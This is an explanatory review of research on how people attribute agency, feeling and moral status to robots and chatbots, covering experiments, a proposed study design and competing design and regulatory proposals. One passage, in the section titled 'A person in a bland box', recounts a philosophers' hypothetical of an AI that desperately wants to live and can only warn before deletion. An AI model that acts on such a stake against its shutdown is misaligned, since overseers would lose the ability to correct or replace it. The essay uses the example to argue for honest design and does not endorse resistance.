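
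The effect of cooperation is even harder to explain by perceived feeling, since a helpful AI is not obviously more able to suffer than an unhelpful one. Trying to avoid damage is more closely linked to pain, yet it was not among the most important features. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people often see AI as a threat and may save their greatest concern for systems that seem well-intentioned. If so, people partly expect an AI to earn their moral concern.

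These were forced choices, like those between the versions of Pepper, so they rank AIs without showing how much anyone cares about them. Pauketat and colleagues give a better idea of how much people care. Their participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In one experiment, Corion either could or could not set its own goals and turn itself on. In another, it either could or could not feel. The sentient Corion, for example, felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze blew into the room. The table shows how much each description raised people's answers, in standard deviations.

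| Corion's capacity | Mind seen in Corion | Support for treating AIs well | Belief that fairness applies to AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Sentience | 2.14 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Both descriptions had a very large effect on how much mind people saw in Corion, but a much smaller effect on moral concern. Part of the reason is that the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, and one story about an office assistant is unlikely to change anyone's view of all of them. Still, if the effect on moral concern is this much smaller even when people are told outright that an AI feels pleasure, the small rise in perceived feeling that a face produces may hardly affect concern.

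The results in the table also complicate the idea that moral concern depends on experience and trust depends on agency. Autonomy raised moral concern at least as much as sentience did, except in two later experiments that varied both capacities together. Sentience had the stronger effect in those, but in the larger one, with 1,451 people, the difference on the moral questions was slight.

People may conflate autonomy and sentience. Participants who read that Corion had one also credited it with more of the other. But this probably doesn't fully explain why autonomy increased moral concern. In the later experiments, participants who were explicitly told that Corion was autonomous but felt nothing still supported better treatment of AIs than those told it had neither capacity. Autonomy alone may therefore increase moral concern. It also made AI seem more harmful, so a designer who emphasises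 a system's independence to win people's trust may alarm them instead.

### When kindness comes first

How people treat a robot may also affect whether they see a mind in it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017), 129 people in Japan read about a relative's housework robot that had broken down. The story had four versions, in which either the participant or the relative repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room.

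People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it. They also thought it had more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, though no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. When people imagined a relative doing the work, it made no difference whether the robot was repaired or moved.

Tanibe and colleagues explain this by how people think about moral acts. A kind act needs someone to benefit from it, so a person who has just been kind to a robot tends to see it as something that can be pleased. They cite earlier experiments by Ward and colleagues in which people thought a robot more capable of pain when someone harmed it.

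People did not see the robot differently when a relative had repaired it, even though it then worked. This suggests that the effect of repairing a robot oneself does not arise simply because that robot works while the one in the next room is still broken. People may instead value whatever they have put effort into, and see a mind in it partly to justify valuing it. The evidence is fairly thin, with about 32 people per version. The effect was clear for pleasure but was not statistically significant for experience as a whole.

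If the finding holds up, a high correlation between perceived mind and moral concern does not show which came first. The finding also suggests that a human-like cue could first change how people treat a robot, and that treating it differently could then lead them to see a mind in it. Ana might thank the clinic's robot out of habit because it has a face and, after months of treating it considerately, begin to feel that somebody is there. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an imaginary repair is very different from a habit of politeness.

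A wish for company may also come before the impression of a mind. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

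Replika users who more strongly wanted company or support on the first day later saw more human-like qualities in it, including consciousness and feeling (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness on the first day did not predict this (0.03), which fits the three-factor theory only if wanting contact matters rather than lacking it. People who saw more human-like qualities in Replika also reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better.

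Guingrich and Graziano infer that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, and that anthropomorphising it leads the chatbot to affect their relationships. But they randomised only who used Replika, not how much mind anyone saw in it, so the inference rests on correlations. People who anthropomorphised Replika more did not differ from the rest on a separate questionnaire about social health.

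The results for the word games are a further reason for doubt. Some players anthropomorphised these games too, and those who did so more also tended to report a greater effect on their relationships. In the researchers' statistical model, this link was as strong for the word games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). Wordle is unlikely to have affected people's relationships by seeming conscious. It is more likely that some people give higher answers to most questions, which may also explain part of the result for Replika.

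## Whether expressive machines without a human form reduce attribution

The clinic's blood-pressure robot needs to show Ana when a reading is under way or the cuff is in the wrong place. It could use an animated face that nods or frowns, a ring of light that gradually fills, or an arm that tilts towards the cuff. The design hypothesis is that the light or the arm is the better choice, because a machine can signal attention, progress and difficulty through movement, light or sound, and people will understand these signals but overestimate its mind less than they would that of a humanoid doing the same job.

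Anderson-Bashan, Megidish and colleagues (2018), in *The Greeting Machine*, give one reason to expect this. People tend to expect human-like behaviour from a humanoid and get frustrated when it falls short. A robot that doesn't look human creates fewer such expectations. The machine also has to be understandable. A sealed metal box would probably attract even less attribution than a robot with a light, but Ana would have to guess what it was doing.

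### Three things a designer can leave out

A human body or face, human speech, and displays of inner states are separate design choices. A smart speaker talks like a person but has no body, and a factory humanoid may have a head and arms but never speak. A desk lamp on a motorised arm may have no human body or voice and still droop as if it were sad.

Displays of inner states also differ in what they suggest. A light that turns red shows that the battery is low, while a head that sinks as the battery runs down also suggests that the machine feels tired. The hypothesis requires only plain signals like the red light, because attention, progress and difficulty can all refer to facts about the machine's operation, such as where its camera points or whether an object is out of reach. But people may read more than these facts into the signals.

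### Triangles with motives

The main objection to the hypothesis is that expression is itself a sign of mind, whatever shape it comes in. The classic evidence is a stop-motion film that Heider and Simmel (1944) made with cardboard shapes for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

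Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 female students and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a woman.

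The movements also affected which motives people saw. In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, including some who thought the other two shapes had provoked it. When another 44 students saw the film in reverse, their stories varied much more.

People readily describe a machine's movements in mental terms even if it looks nothing like a person, but it is less clear that they believe what they are saying. Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc, explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. Their students may have used such words for the same reason. The film also showed fights and chases, so it was more like a silent cartoon than a lamp tilting towards a book. It had no human-shaped character for comparison,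 so it can't show whether people would have seen more mind in one.

Removing the human form could also change the kind of mind people see. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) summarises earlier findings that people rate typical humans high on both agency and experience, mammals low on agency but high on experience, and robots high on agency but low on experience. A machine that moves like a puppy might therefore seem less able to plan than a humanoid but more able to feel. In Ladak's survey, the robot dog Jennie was rated lower on agency and higher on experience than the other AI systems. This shift would be a problem for anyone worried about over-attribution, because the evidence for feeling in machines is weaker than for any other mental capacity.

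### A lamp that hesitates

Apple researchers built a robot that puts much of the hypothesis into practice. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, mounted a lamp head on a robotic arm and gave it a light, a projector, cameras and a voice. It has no face, although they note that its head and arm suggest a head and neck, and that its light and camera can serve as eyes. They describe the aim of its movements as maximising

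F + γE

where F is how well a movement achieves the task, E is how well it expresses things like intention, attention or emotion, and γ is the weight given to expression. When γ is zero, the lamp just does the task. When γ is higher, it reaches the same goal in a more expressive way. If someone asks it to reach a note that is too far away, for example, the plain lamp stretches to its limit and then says that it can't. The expressive lamp hesitates, strains forward, turns back to the person and shakes its head before speaking.

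Twenty-one employees watched videos of both versions doing six tasks and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with six statements. The statements covered the lamp's human-likeness, intelligence and character, and how engaging it was. The expressive lamp averaged 56 and the plain one 29. The difference was clearest for character, followed by human-likeness, and least clear for intelligence. The statistical tests appear to treat about 750 ratings of each version as if each came from a different person, which exaggerates how certain the result is. But a 27-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

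Many participants compared the expressive lamp to a puppy or a child, and one said of its dancing that "it looks like it's having fun". They were more likely to call the plain lamp a tool, but some still described it in mental terms. One participant thought it "seemed to struggle" as it stretched towards the note, and another found it creepy in conversation because it hardly moved and seemed to be staring. People may therefore see a mental state even in a machine without expression, since they can interpret stillness as a sign of one.

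The results are mixed on whether expression made the lamp easier to understand. Some participants correctly interpreted the lamp's turning towards the person as a request for feedback. In the three practical tasks, however, expression had no significant effect on how intelligent or engaging the lamp seemed, and some participants thought it made the lamp less predictable or steady. The researchers did not test whether people could tell what the lamp would do next.

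This is good evidence that expression can make a machine without a human form seem more human-like. It does not show that the lamp would seem to have as much of a mind as a humanoid, because the study included no humanoid and no scale for agency or experience. The lamp also spoke in both versions, so the study cannot show the effect of leaving out speech.

### A ball that rolls away

The Greeting Machine is a small ball that rolls over a larger dome. It has no human form and does not speak, and its designers tried to keep the ball from looking like a pupil or a nose. Anderson-Bashan and colleagues asked 26 students to walk into a room eight times. Each time, the ball rolled either to the front of the dome, towards the student, or away to the back. The researchers then interviewed each student for about ten minutes.

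Most students described a social encounter. When the ball rolled towards them, they usually found it welcoming, although one compared it to an aggressive dog staring from behind a gate. When it rolled away, some thought it was shy or scared, and others felt it was rejecting or judging them. One student found it strange to have feelings about the ball, because "it's an object and it shouldn't make me feel anything". Another imagined keeping it in the office for company on late nights, while knowing that nobody else would be there.

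These last two students seem to have felt social presence without believing that the ball had a mind. The same may be true of the others, since the researchers only interviewed participants and did not ask them to rate the ball's agency or experience. The interviewers also asked what participants thought the object was doing, which encourages answers about intentions. Anderson-Bashan and colleagues cite research in which people saw an automatic door as welcoming because of how it opened. Similarly, the moving cursor on a screen made some of Yin's participants feel watched.

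The study of the ball suggests that leaving out a human body and speech does little to reduce attribution if the machine still displays an attitude towards people. The ball's designers worked with an animator, a puppeteer and other movement experts to make it seem willing or unwilling to interact. People might attribute much less to a light that shows a task's progress, but the study did not test this.

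How often a machine displays emotion may matter too. *EmoACT* also tested a robot that displayed emotions less often than the one that seemed more able to feel. This robot did not differ significantly from the basic version on most measures, though it did on agency. So occasional displays may not lead people to see much more feeling in a machine, even if frequent ones do.

### Speech and baby sounds from a jelly robot

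Replacing speech with wordless sounds could also change which capacities people attribute. Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, tested this with a small robot made of gelatin, sugar and apple juice, which sways when air fills its internal chambers. They showed 1,094 people in Japan two videos. In one, the robot advised a person in a deep synthetic male voice. In the other, it made baby-like sounds in response to a waving hand, an inflating toy and a bell.

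Participants rated the robot in each video on the 18 capacities from Gray's survey. The talking robot scored 0.98 higher on agency, and the one with baby sounds scored 0.78 higher on experience, where 1 is roughly a standard deviation. Replacing speech with baby sounds therefore made people see less ability to think and plan, but more ability to feel.

This is the clearest sign that one kind of attributed mind can replace another, but the sounds may not have caused it. The researchers had modelled the adviser on a god or strict mentor and the other character on a baby, so the robot's behaviour differed as much as its voice. In the baby video, the person also named the robot's emotions aloud, for example by asking whether it was surprised. Each participant rated both videos, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

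The robot's design was also partly human-like. It had thin arms and eyes drawn in edible ink, and a baby's voice is still a human voice, as Shimoyama and colleagues acknowledge. A rising tone at the end of a task might not make people attribute any more feeling to a robot.

The difference in perceived feeling did not clearly translate into a difference in moral concern. People expected to feel about as guilty about eating either robot, and were slightly more reluctant to eat the one that talked. Ratings of experience correlated only weakly with expected guilt (r = 0.19). This fits the other evidence that perceived feeling has a limited effect on concern, although people may not have taken a question about eating a talking jelly robot very seriously.

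### Comparisons with a humanoid

None of these experiments compared the expressive machine with a humanoid, the comparison on which the design hypothesis depends. Experiments that make this comparison and measure both agency and experience seem to be rare.

Crowell and colleagues came fairly close to testing this. They showed 99 students a video of a person talking with either Nao, the small humanoid, or PeopleBot, a non-humanoid robot about five feet tall with cameras on top and grippers at the front. The two robots had the same voice and script, and their movements were as similar as the researchers could make them. The students then ranked 14 adjectives by how well they described the robot. Seven were human-like traits, such as "thoughtful" and "jealous", and seven described behaviour, such as "agile" and "lethargic". The human-like traits ranked higher for PeopleBot than for Nao (p =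 0.02), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The ranking method makes this apparent evidence against the hypothesis hard to interpret. The 14 adjectives are ranked against each other, so if one group moves up, the other must move down. Nao may have seemed more agile and energetic than PeopleBot, which would have pushed "thoughtful" and "jealous" down its list even if students thought the two robots were equally thoughtful and jealous.

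A checklist on which students marked each adjective true or false avoids this problem. Crowell and colleagues treat the results as further evidence that people saw more human-like traits in PeopleBot, but their reported analysis found no significant effect of the robot's form on those adjectives. They also suspect that Nao, at less than two feet tall, seemed like a toy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a non-human form lowers or raises attribution.

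Surveys of existing machines fit the hypothesis better. Ladak and colleagues describe an earlier survey of eight systems in which two humanoids, Sophia and Atlas, received the highest ratings for both agency and experience. Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, received the lowest for experience, and Beam, a video screen on wheels, the lowest for agency. But Sophia talks and Atlas does acrobatics, while Roomba cleans floors, so people may have been rating what the machines do as much as how they look.

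A non-human form may also leave much of the attribution in place. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* found that people expected more human-like explanations from robots that looked more human, but fairly human-like ones from every robot. The researchers suggest this was because they had introduced each robot as working independently around the house and able to explain itself. If so, changing the body removes only part of the reason people see a mind. Making the body less human may have even less effect when a robot already looks mechanical, since Martini's ratings hardly changed across the mechanical end of the range.

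### An AI counsellor that talks about its feelings

A chatbot has no body, but designers can change its picture and what it says about itself. Jang and colleagues varied both in an experiment with 193 Korean university students. Each student had one text chat with an AI counsellor called Cure about academic stress, relationships and time management. Cure's messages were scripted, and the students chose from prewritten replies. Cure's picture showed either a woman or a faceless robotic device.

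The researchers also gave Cure three levels of self-disclosure. With no disclosure, it presented information about each problem as plain fact. With low disclosure, it described a hurtful experience that someone else had told it about. With high disclosure, it described the experience as its own and said how bad it had felt.

After the chat, the students rated how close they felt to Cure and how human-like it seemed, both from 1 to 7. The human-likeness score, which the researchers call anthropomorphism, averages five ratings, each between a pair of opposites such as "machine-like" and "human-like" or "unconscious" and "conscious". The averages below are adjusted for students' prior views of AI counsellors. The anthropomorphism score for the woman's picture with low disclosure is calculated from the reported coefficients.

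| Disclosure | Anthropomorphism, device | Anthropomorphism, woman | Closeness, device | Closeness, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| Low | 4.24 | 3.28 | 4.21 | 3.35 |
| High | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.11 |

Cure seemed more human-like with low disclosure than with none, whichever picture was shown. Raising disclosure from low to high lowered anthropomorphism by 0.98 points when the picture showed a device but hardly changed it when the picture showed a woman. The same increase reduced closeness with the device picture and raised it with the picture of the woman. Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern.

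Jang and colleagues think deep disclosure clashes with people's expectation that machines cannot feel, and that a human picture reduces the clash. This fits people's unease about Gray and Wegner's supercomputer. The students did not find deep disclosure more inappropriate, so the drop is probably not just a reaction to a counsellor who overshares. But the students may not have believed that a robotic device had been hurt. The researchers did not measure eeriness or whether students felt deceived, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

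Their statistical model suggests that when the device disclosed deep feelings, students felt less close to it and trusted it less because it seemed less human-like. But students gave all these ratings after the same chat, so feeling close to Cure could instead have made it seem more human-like.

The difference between the two pictures is also uncertain. The overall test of whether the effect of disclosure on anthropomorphism depended on the picture gave p = 0.051, or 0.102 after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers treat the pattern as descriptive. They also removed 21 of the 52 students who saw the device with low disclosure, because many responses arrived within a short time and differed from the others even before the chat. Removing them may have been sensible, but the peak in the table comes from the remaining 31.

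These results are also a poor test of over-attribution, because anthropomorphism on this scale is not the same as attributed feeling. The device scored higher overall than the woman, whereas studies of faces would lead us to expect the reverse if the scale measured attributed mind. The scale also includes "fake" and "artificial", and students may have thought that a photograph of a woman was a fake picture for a chatbot.

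In a separate check, 41 adults read samples of all three depths of disclosure and rated Cure as more able to feel the more it disclosed (3.24, 3.78 and 4.34). Deep disclosure could therefore have made the robotic device seem both more able to feel and less human-like. The main experiment can't settle this, because students answered questions about the minds of AI counsellors only before the chat.

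At least in this experiment, a faceless picture did not make Cure seem less human-like. The version with a device picture and low disclosure had the highest anthropomorphism score of the six. Jang and colleagues warn that a human picture may make deep claims about feelings more convincing. They did not test a chatbot without a picture, which is the kind most people encounter.

### Taking human-like language out of chatbots

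Cure's plain version also tests the effect of removing human-like language. In the check with 41 adults, replacing high disclosure with plain facts lowered Cure's experience rating by 1.10 points (about 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the reported figures). This was a large change, but each person read all three versions and may have exaggerated the contrast.

Changing a chatbot's general style seems to have a smaller effect. In experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues and by Reani and colleagues, people found the plainer chatbots only slightly less human-like than the friendlier ones. Removing a chatbot's statements about its own feelings may therefore reduce how much feeling people see in it more than removing its name or small talk would.

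No single experiment has compared the two kinds of change, and the studies use different scales. But the idea fits Kang and colleagues' finding that text often seemed more conscious when it contained self-reflection or expressed emotion. It also makes sense, because a chatbot that says it feels lonely is making a claim about its own mind, unlike one that chats about the weather.

Despite this benefit, people may like using the chatbot less. Students felt almost one point closer to the robotic version of Cure when it told them about someone else's experience than when it gave only facts. Cure did not have to claim any feelings at this low level of disclosure, but it did imply that it had counselled other people and remembered them. A chatbot could perhaps keep some of this closeness by describing common experiences without pretending to have had them or heard about them in person.

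### A test that could settle the question

A good test of the design hypothesis would cross human and non-human form with low and high expressiveness. All four machines would run the same AI model, follow the same script and do the same task. They would either all use the same voice or all stay silent. They should also be about the same size, to avoid the problem with Nao. The non-human ones should have no eyes, because eyes alone can raise ratings.

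Matching the expressiveness of a humanoid and a machine without a human form would be the hardest part of comparing them. A ring of light cannot frown as a humanoid can, so the researchers would have to match what the signals mean instead of the movements. For instance, both machines might signal at the same moment that an object is out of reach. A pilot study could check that people recognise the two signals equally often. Otherwise the humanoid might get higher ratings just because its signals were clearer.

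During the task, researchers should pause and ask participants what the machine is attending to and what it will do next. This would test whether the non-human machine is understandable. Afterwards, participants would rate agency and experience separately, with "none" and "don't know" available as answers. For each capacity, with M as the average rating, the most important comparison is

M(human form, expressive) − M(non-human form, expressive)

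A positive result means that people attribute less of that capacity to the non-human machine. A more complicated question is whether expression adds less mind to a non-human form than to a human one. That is an interaction, a difference between two differences:

[M(human, expressive) − M(human, plain)] − [M(non-human, expressive) − M(non-human, plain)]

The hypothesis does not require an interaction between form and expression. If expression raises both machines' ratings by 10 points, but the humanoid started 15 points higher, the non-human machine still ends up 15 points lower. The interaction is useful for a designer who has already chosen a non-human body and needs to know whether expression can be added without greatly increasing the mind people attribute to the machine.

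These invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, show why researchers need to measure agency and experience separately:

| Machine | Real reduction: agency | Real reduction: experience | Substitution: agency | Substitution: experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human form, plain | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Human form, expressive | 45 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Non-human form, plain | 25 | 8 | 25 | 8 |
| Non-human form, expressive | 30 | 15 | 25 | 40 |

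In the first case, the expressive non-human machine scores 15 points lower than the expressive humanoid on both agency and experience. In the second, it scores 20 points lower on agency but 10 points higher on experience, so people see an animal-like mind in it instead of a somewhat human one. Adding the two scores would hide this difference, because the total would fall from 75 to 65 and suggest that the non-human form had reduced attribution. Asking how human-like the machine seemed would also hide it, because a machine that seemed like a puppy would get a low rating too.

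Even a real reduction in attribution could lead people to underestimate a machine that plans well, so the researchers should also compare agency ratings with the machine's abilities.

The test would need far more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.2 standard deviations, the same threshold that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose for trust. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level of 0.05, a comparison between two groups needs

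2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393 people per group

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. An interaction of the same size needs twice as many people in each cell, because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two:

4 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 785 people per cell

That is about 3,140 people altogether. With about 32 people per version, as in the counselling experiment, a two-by-two comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about one standard deviation, which is very large. If the effect of form were nearer half a standard deviation, roughly what Kaspar's face produced in its first experiment, detecting it would take about 63 people per group, and detecting an interaction of that size would take about 126 per cell.

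Testing several robots of each kind would give a better idea of whether the human form itself affects ratings. If a study used only one lamp and one humanoid, and the lamp got lower ratings, the reason could be the lamp's colour or a particularly charming humanoid. Adding participants would not rule out these explanations.

An experiment with thousands of people would almost certainly have to use videos, but effects on screen may disappear when people meet a real robot, as they did in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter et al., 2020). A smaller experiment with the machines in the room would be a valuable check, even if it could detect only large effects. It should last long enough for people to get used to the machines, since a lamp that seems like a puppy on the first day may no longer seem like one after a month.

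## Proposals for how minded an AI system should appear

Even if we knew how much each cue adds to the mind people see in a machine, we would still have to decide how much mind it should appear to have. A clinic, for example, could give its blood-pressure robot a smiling face, a ring of light, or a voice that occasionally mentions that it has no feelings. The right choice depends on what the robot can actually feel and on what people do when they misjudge what it feels.

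### Avoiding signs of consciousness

One proposal is to leave out signs of consciousness altogether. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, written while he led Microsoft AI, Suleyman (2025) predicts that developers could soon build an AI that seems conscious in every outward way but has no inner life. Such an AI would speak fluently, show empathy, have a long memory, claim to have experiences, appear to have desires, and be free to set goals and act on them.

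Suleyman worries most that many people will believe the illusion that AI is conscious strongly enough to campaign for AI rights, at the expense of humans and animals. He wants AI to be as useful as possible "while minimizing markers of consciousness". He thinks it should not claim to feel jealous, to suffer or to want independence. He also wants developers to build in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

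British researchers took a weaker position in the principles of robotics they wrote in 2010 for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. They held that a robot's machine nature should be transparent and that its design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users. This would allow a robot to have a human face, as long as people could tell it was a machine.

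Suleyman's proposal depends on the claim that removing these signs makes people less likely to think an AI is conscious. The experiments partly support this. People thought the AI counsellor Cure was less able to feel when it did not describe feelings of its own. But the chatbot that 75% of people rated as conscious had been instructed not to claim human characteristics, so leaving out such claims may not be enough.

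Some signs of a mind are also hard to remove because they make AI useful. Suleyman wants to keep memory, planning and a good deal of autonomy. Yet when Pauketat and colleagues described the office assistant Corion as autonomous, people also thought it was more able to feel. An AI that never mentions feelings might still seem to have them because it works independently.

There is less support for Suleyman's prediction that belief in AI consciousness will lead to a large campaign for AI rights. Reading that Corion could feel made people only slightly more supportive of treating AIs well, though his prediction is about companions that remember a person for years. A small number of committed believers could also start a campaign even if the average person hardly changed their mind.

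### Matching appearance to moral status

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that an AI should prompt emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status (whether it matters for its own sake). Users overshoot if they react as though it had more moral status or a greater capacity for welfare than it has, and undershoot if they react as though it had less.

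Users can also misread what an AI system feels. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine sentient digital assistants that want rest but whose makers designed them to seem happy working all 168 hours of the week. Users who care a great deal about these assistants might still give them more work.

If no current AI has moral status, designers following this policy would do much the same as Suleyman advises. The two proposals differ if a system might be able to feel, because Schwitzgebel and Sebo would then want its design to show that possibility.

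Their proposal assumes that designers can control how strongly people react and that these reactions affect how people treat the system. Some evidence supports the second assumption. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people gave robots more moral consideration after reading that the robots could feel. In another, by Nijssen and colleagues, people were less willing to sacrifice entities described as having emotions.

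The first assumption is harder to support, because designers would need to produce the right amount of concern, and the experiments mostly show only that a cue raises or lowers it. People also react very differently to the same design, as they did to Reani's financial adviser, so a design that produced the right reaction on average could still leave many people caring too much and many others too little. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest starting with one design for everyone and adapting it to particular groups where feasible, though they acknowledge that people might find this invasive.

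### A person in a bland box

Schwitzgebel and Sebo also imagine an AI with all the interests of an adult human, housed in a plain box that can only display text. It desperately wants to live, but when someone is about to delete it, it can only warn that this will cancel its ongoing tasks and ask whether to continue. Few people would kill a child who was begging for its life if the reward were a raise from $100,000 to $110,000, but they might delete the AI for a similar gain, even if they knew it was a person.

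If an AI can suffer, housing it in a box that makes it seem unfeeling misleads people. This is as much a failure of design as giving an unfeeling robot a face that makes it seem to suffer.

In the experiments, a human-like body was among the features that most increased how wrong people thought it would be to harm an AI, so people might neglect a sentient system without one. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare this to how people often attribute less welfare to farmed crabs and shrimps than to cats and dogs.

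A clear statement about whether an AI can feel pain might partly substitute for a human-like face. In Oudah's experiment, the bot's picture no longer had a detectable effect on people's generosity once they had read whether it could feel pain. But they had little money at stake and no reason to doubt the description. Someone who would profit from deleting an AI might be less willing to believe that it could suffer.

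Under Suleyman's proposal, an AI that could suffer would never say so. He replies that there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's AI and calls work on model welfare (the possible interests of AI systems) "premature, and frankly dangerous". But he also expects claims that an AI is conscious to be very hard to refute. If so, developers cannot rule out that his policy would hide real suffering.

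Suleyman could reasonably answer that a chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, so removing them loses little information. This seems right for current chatbots, but poor evidence is a reason to look for better evidence, and he treats the question of whether AI is actually conscious as a distraction for now.

Designers could also make appearance and reality match by changing what the system feels, but this could be much worse than the mismatch. For example, if characters in a violent video game only seem to suffer, nobody should fix the mismatch by making them really suffer.

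### When experts disagree

Designers cannot match an AI's appearance to its moral status if nobody knows what that status is. Schwitzgebel has separately proposed avoiding this problem by not creating systems whose moral standing is radically unclear. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this proposal but cautions that developers may not be able to go directly from clearly unconscious systems to clearly sentient ones. It recommends that, while the uncertainty lasts, designers avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour or from what an AI says about itself.

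This protects against overshooting but could make undershooting more likely. Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that the design reflect the uncertainty instead. If asked about its moral status, an AI could say that it is uncertain and explain why. Systems that are more likely to matter morally could also have more features that elicit empathy, such as faces and voices.

They add that users should end up uncertain about the AI's status rather than confident that it is middling. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI suffers as intensely as a person, while Ben is sure that it suffers a tenth as much. Both might rate its capacity for suffering at 10 out of 100, but Ana has more reason to look for further evidence. To find out whether an interface conveys uncertainty, a designer therefore has to ask people how sure they are, as well as how much they think the AI feels.

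Experts might also think that a system probably has agency but probably isn't sentient, in which case its design should suggest agency without feeling. This may be possible, since the jelly robot seemed more able to think when it talked and more able to feel when it made baby sounds. A face would be a poor choice, because the one in Broadbent's study raised ratings of both agency and experience, and Kaspar's raised only experience.

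If designers know that a type of chatbot usually leads people to see too much mind in it, they can also tone down its human-like features to make people's judgments more accurate. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think it is harder to justify making a system seem less minded than it may really be on the grounds that over-attribution would do more harm than under-attribution. Their example is a chatbot that could persuade users to hurt themselves if they saw it as human. Toning down its human-like features might save lives, but it is arguably a kind of deception.

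For today's chatbots, the practical disagreement is fairly narrow. A designer can leave out unprompted talk of feelings, as Suleyman wants, and still let the chatbot explain the uncertainty about whether it is conscious when someone asks. Suleyman wants it to say that it is not conscious. That may well be true of current chatbots, but a company would have a commercial reason to keep that answer even if the evidence changed.

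### Fitting safeguards to use and culture

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object to blanket restrictions on human-like design. They would allow human-like design in lower-risk conversations and adapt safeguards to what the AI is for, what it can do and who uses it. In their first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used.

This proposal assumes that the risks differ between uses and cultures, and that regulators can tell where they are greatest. The study found that human-like design did not raise trust overall, which is evidence against the idea that it always leads to over-trust. But the study did not test whether people became dependent on the chatbot or felt obligations towards it, which are also possible harms.

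Some evidence suggests that culture matters. On average, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the first study's chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In the second study, the most human-like version raised these ratings significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The national samples were so small that a similar effect could easily be significant in one country and not in another, so this does not establish that the effect differed.

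It may also be hard to guess which users need protection. In the first study, ratings of human-likeness rose with age and then fell, following a curve of the form

rating = a + 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age²

The curve for this sample peaks at 0.058 ÷ (2 × 0.0006), or about 48 years, so a regulator would have been wrong to assume that the oldest users found chatbots most human-like. But people who find a chatbot human-like are not necessarily the ones it is most likely to harm.

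The results support testing human-like design in more places and in riskier conversations, but a regulator can't yet use them to decide which safeguards a particular country needs. The researchers did this work at Google, which sells chatbots, so it would be useful for others to repeat it.

### What "this is an AI" leaves out

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is an obvious safeguard, but it answers the question of whether a person is on the other end, not whether the AI can feel. If someone is unsure what she is talking to, the probability she should give to its being able to feel is

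P(feels) = P(human) + P(AI) × q

where q is the probability that it can feel if it is an AI. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that she is chatting with a human, and her q is 5%. Her total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 34%, and a label saying "this is an AI" brings it down to 5%. Ben also thinks there is a 30% chance of a human, but his q is 60%. The same label takes him only from 72% to 60%.

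So the label corrects people who mistake an AI for a person, but it gives no reason to change q. Schimmelpfennig's participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and most of them still rated it as conscious.

A label saying "I am not sentient" would address the right question, but Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that people might believe it and still feel that an expressive face belongs to something sentient. People might also neglect a faceless box even if they believe its label saying it is sentient. Yam's experiments do suggest that a blunt statement can lower ratings of a robot's feelings, at least for a few minutes. A company knows whether its product is an AI but may not know whether it feels, so a label about sentience needs much stronger evidence than one saying the product is an AI.

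Strong feelings about an AI are not always a problem. Someone might mourn an AI companion as they would a character in a game, which is fine as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that governments might let adults buy clearly labelled AI that evokes the wrong emotions but ban its sale to children.

### What current laws require

Current rules on human-like AI mostly concern disclosure and conduct, not appearance. China has some of the most detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, 2026) took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They could therefore apply to a companion lamp with no face but would not apply to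 a humanoid that only answers customers' questions.

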